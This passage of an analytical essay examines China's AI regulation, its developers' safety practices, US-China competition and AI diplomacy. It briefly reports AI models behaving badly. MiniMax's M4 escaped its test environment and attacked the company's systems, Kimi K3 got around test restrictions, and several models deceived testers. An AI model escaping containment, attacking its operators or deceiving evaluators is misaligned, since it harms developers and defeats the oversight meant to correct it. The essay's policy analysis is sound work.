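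More specific guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, followed in May 2026. Under them, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that a third version of the framework, published in September, extends to agents and open-source models.

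Regulators have so far punished companies for much smaller things. Mills's examples of enforcement in 2026 are the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI, which broke rules on labelling AI-generated content. In July the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions two concerns, data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

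Chinese courts may give companies another reason to be careful. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court now holds providers of generative software liable only if they were at fault, but that, under the official commentary, the care expected of developers rises as their systems become more autonomous. This should help with ordinary accidents, but it would do little about an AI that escaped for good, since a lawsuit comes after the damage.

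China may adopt stronger AI rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report from November, describes planned standards that would cover AI systems from development to use. The standards are partly meant to stop increasingly capable AI from escaping control. The government has given no timetable.

No published rule provides for the people with a foot on the brake that Shih predicted. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated, though developers may hire outside assessors. Party cells and censorship teams could do some of the monitoring unannounced, but while their members know how to recognise forbidden speech, they don't know how to recognise a model that is deceiving its testers.

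The United States has less doctrine than China about loss of control, but more protection for people who raise the alarm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Mills puts its penalties at up to $1 million, a trivial sum for these companies. The White House has been less keen on regulation. When Xi called for safeguards during his visit in September, Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi has spoken more cautiously about AI than Trump, but American engineers can publicly disagree with either leader.

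### What Chinese developers do

Jackson Wagner, who doubted that China would share AI's wealth, also thought in 2025 that its AI community had barely considered superintelligence. He asked where China's equivalents of the British and American government safety institutes were, which prominent Chinese scientists had warned of extinction, and whether any Chinese laboratory had published a detailed safety plan or had staff resign in protest. Another commenter cited in reply a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, as evidence that Chinese experts did discuss extreme risks, though much less prominently than Americans did.

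Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy for assessing the large-scale risks of its models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. A few days later MiniMax announced M4, a model that during testing had broken published encryption schemes, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped its test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences, removed some abilities from the public version and said it would offer them only to approved research institutions in China.

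Ma writes for Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible. However, a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have mentioned that its model had attacked it. The disclosure counts against Grunewald's expectation of secrecy, although MiniMax made it while launching a product and after bringing the problem under control. The disclosure also does not show what a company would do about an accident that embarrassed the party.

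The decision to delay releasing model weights matters more than the policy documents. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model or remove its safeguards. No official in DeepSeek's headquarters can shut down a copy in Brazil. Yet China's leading developers have published weights for years with the government's knowledge. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model, had got around the restrictions of its test environment. A party determined to be able to stop every dangerous AI would have restricted open weights long ago. China's leaders either did not think these models threatened their rule or valued the worldwide influence more.

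Some people suspect that censorship makes Chinese models more dangerous, because training a model to mislead users about politics may also teach it to deceive in general. The June essay looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 behaved deceptively in 14.5% of tests, against 47% and 59% for two older open models from OpenAI. Two American models are too few to show that Chinese models are more honest, but the result counts against the theory.

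### Do China's chip choices show restraint?

The June essay cites China's chip policy as evidence that the country will accept slower progress. After the United States lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government kept them out to protect its own chip industry. The essay also notes that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion into American AI. Adding $56 billion, the highest estimate of Chinese government funding the author could find, brings China's total to about a quarter of the American private figure.

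Both facts show that China has not committed everything to reaching powerful AI first, but they are weak evidence about whether it fears the technology. A government that expected a ten-year race would also give up some foreign chips now to have its own later, especially if its rival could cut off the supply at any time. Low spending could reflect caution, but it could also reflect weaker venture capital and a shortage of chips to buy. Chinese companies pay several times the usual price for servers with Nvidia's newest chips, which suggests that their government has not told them to slow down.

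### Would an American lead be safer?

Oscar Delaney argues for an American lead partly on safety grounds. Most research on how AI might escape control, and how to prevent it, comes from the West, so he expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into prevention. He also thinks that since the United States is ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be small and both countries would race recklessly, while an American lead could be large enough to allow a pause.

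As Grunewald describes it, people rarely get to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. Their decisions are more likely to affect whether China gets there roughly three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. A three-month pause for safety work would use up between half and all of the shorter lead, but at most half of the longer one.

A lead in AI improves safety only if the leading country uses the extra time to make AI safer, and Delaney admitted he did not know whether the United States would. Trump gave a reason to doubt it in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States won't slow down because it wants to keep its lead, a longer lead won't make AI safer.

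The June essay adds that Chinese laboratories may stay close to the frontier partly by training their models on the output of American ones. The Trump administration has accused them of copying American models, and China calls the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, an American pause would slow Chinese laboratories too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than the simple subtraction suggests.

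Delaney conceded that a Chinese lead would have one small advantage, because the state would probably have centralised development by then and Chinese companies would no longer be racing one another. A reader told him that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover seriously, and that Hinton thought China more likely than the United States to act on it. Delaney welcomed this but still thought that more people in the West work on the problem. He and Hinton may both be right, because a senior official can order a halt without understanding the research, but would still need researchers who know when to ask for one.

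### China's AI diplomacy

China has proposed to govern AI internationally through a body it founded. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. The organization is outside the United Nations system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries.

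The organisation cannot do much about powerful AI without the United States, where the strongest models are. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, compares Xi's offer of Chinese AI to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad. That comparison seems right, because the organisation looks more like a way to win customers and influence than to restrain anyone's laboratories.

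Talks with Washington bear more directly on safety. During Xi's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstanding between "our two systems".

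### Rival or competitor?

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, was blunter in his July 2020 speech "Communist China and the Free World's Future", in which he described Xi as a true believer in a bankrupt ideology. People who call China communist in this sense expect it to spread its system and to treat any agreement as a pause in the struggle. People who call China state capitalist usually have subsidies and unfair competition in mind. A competitor of that kind wants markets and technology, and other countries can bargain with it. The European Union used both ideas in 2019, when it called China an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" in the same document.

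*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) uses the idea of a security dilemma to explain how rich countries moved from the commercial view towards the hostile one. In a security dilemma, one country's attempt to protect itself frightens others, whose response makes the first country less safe. The idea usually concerns weapons, but the paper applies it to companies.

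In their account, the cycle began with fear in Beijing. The financial crisis of 2008 exposed China's dependence on exports. In 2013 and 2014, documents leaked by the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had broken into the Chinese company Huawei's servers. American firms then supplied much of China's network equipment. The party responded with an industrial plan to replace foreign technology, a policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the army, and a series of security laws. The intelligence law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to help with intelligence work and keep it secret.

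These measures may have been defensive, but foreigners could no longer distinguish Chinese companies from the party. In 2015 the American committee that reviews foreign investments approved Chinese purchases of two chip designers, for $640 million and $1.9 billion. In 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese bid for the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip machinery, partly because a state fund was paying for it. In 2018 Congress extended reviews from controlling stakes to any stake in sensitive technology. Senator John Cornyn, who co-sponsored the law, saw "no real difference" in security risk between state-owned and private Chinese firms. Beijing in turn threatened to withdraw investment from countries that kept Chinese companies out of their 5G networks.

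The backlash began before Donald Trump took office, which supports Pearson and colleagues against people who attribute it to him. The timing is weaker evidence of whether the backlash came from fear of the party's reach into companies or fear of a stronger China, because China's 2015 industrial plan aimed to catch up with the West in the same technologies. Comparison with Japan helps a little to separate the two. In the 1980s many Americans feared Japanese takeovers, and some legislators wanted to review any purchase that affected "essential commerce". Congress rejected that as too broad and limited the reviews to national security. But Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so its companies' independence from a ruling party was only one of several differences from China.

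Pearson and colleagues limit their claim to rich countries and to large companies in sensitive industries, of which AI companies are now the clearest examples. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. When Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, Global Times dismissed the call as a "Cold War" tactic. China's travel rules for AI staff may be meant to prevent leaks, but an American official can easily read them as proof that DeepSeek's engineers work for the state.

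### What each reading implies for policy

| | China as a communist rival | China as a state capitalist competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | refuse every advanced chip, since each one strengthens a hostile system | sell chips when the price or the concessions are good enough |
| Safety agreements | expect China to sign and then cheat | expect China to sign whatever pays |
| Chinese promises | discount them, because the struggle comes first | trust them while the bargain stays profitable |

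The case for restricting chip sales rests on what the buyer could do with the chips and who else might get them, not on the buyer's ideology. In 2023 the United States also began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is communist. But refusing all sales strengthens the officials in Beijing who want China to make its own chips, as Snowden's revelations did. The view that China's motives are purely commercial doesn't easily explain why it didn't buy the H200, since a country that only wanted good chips at a good price would have done so.

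The Soviet Union was communist, but it didn't always cheat on arms agreements. In 1972 it signed treaties limiting nuclear missiles and banning biological weapons. It largely kept to the missile limits, which American satellites could check by counting silos, but for almost two decades it also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme that satellites couldn't see. The same party with the same ideology did both, so the chance of detection predicts its conduct better than its ideology does. Unfortunately, AI is also hard to monitor, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't see what the chips inside it are computing.

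The commercial reading wrongly implies that the United States could secure restraint with tariff cuts or chips. The party is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, whatever it is offered. But it has its own reason to want an agreement, which is missing from this reading. If both countries slowed down together, the danger of falling behind, *q*, would shrink, and leaders who cared only about power would be more willing to stop a project that frightened them. An agreement on AI that escapes human control is therefore more promising than one on surveillance, which the party regards as a source of safety. It would still need some way to check compliance, because each side would gain if only the other slowed down.

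Neither label helps much in predicting whether a particular promise will last. No Chinese court or voter can hold Xi to his word, and American presidents also abandon agreements, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The promise of an incident channel will be fairly easy to judge, because the channel works only if officials answer calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon reported that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

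A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A fast-moving accident might leave only hours to respond. If a Chinese regulator has to wait for Xi's approval before warning Washington, the channel could fail even though both governments meant to use it.
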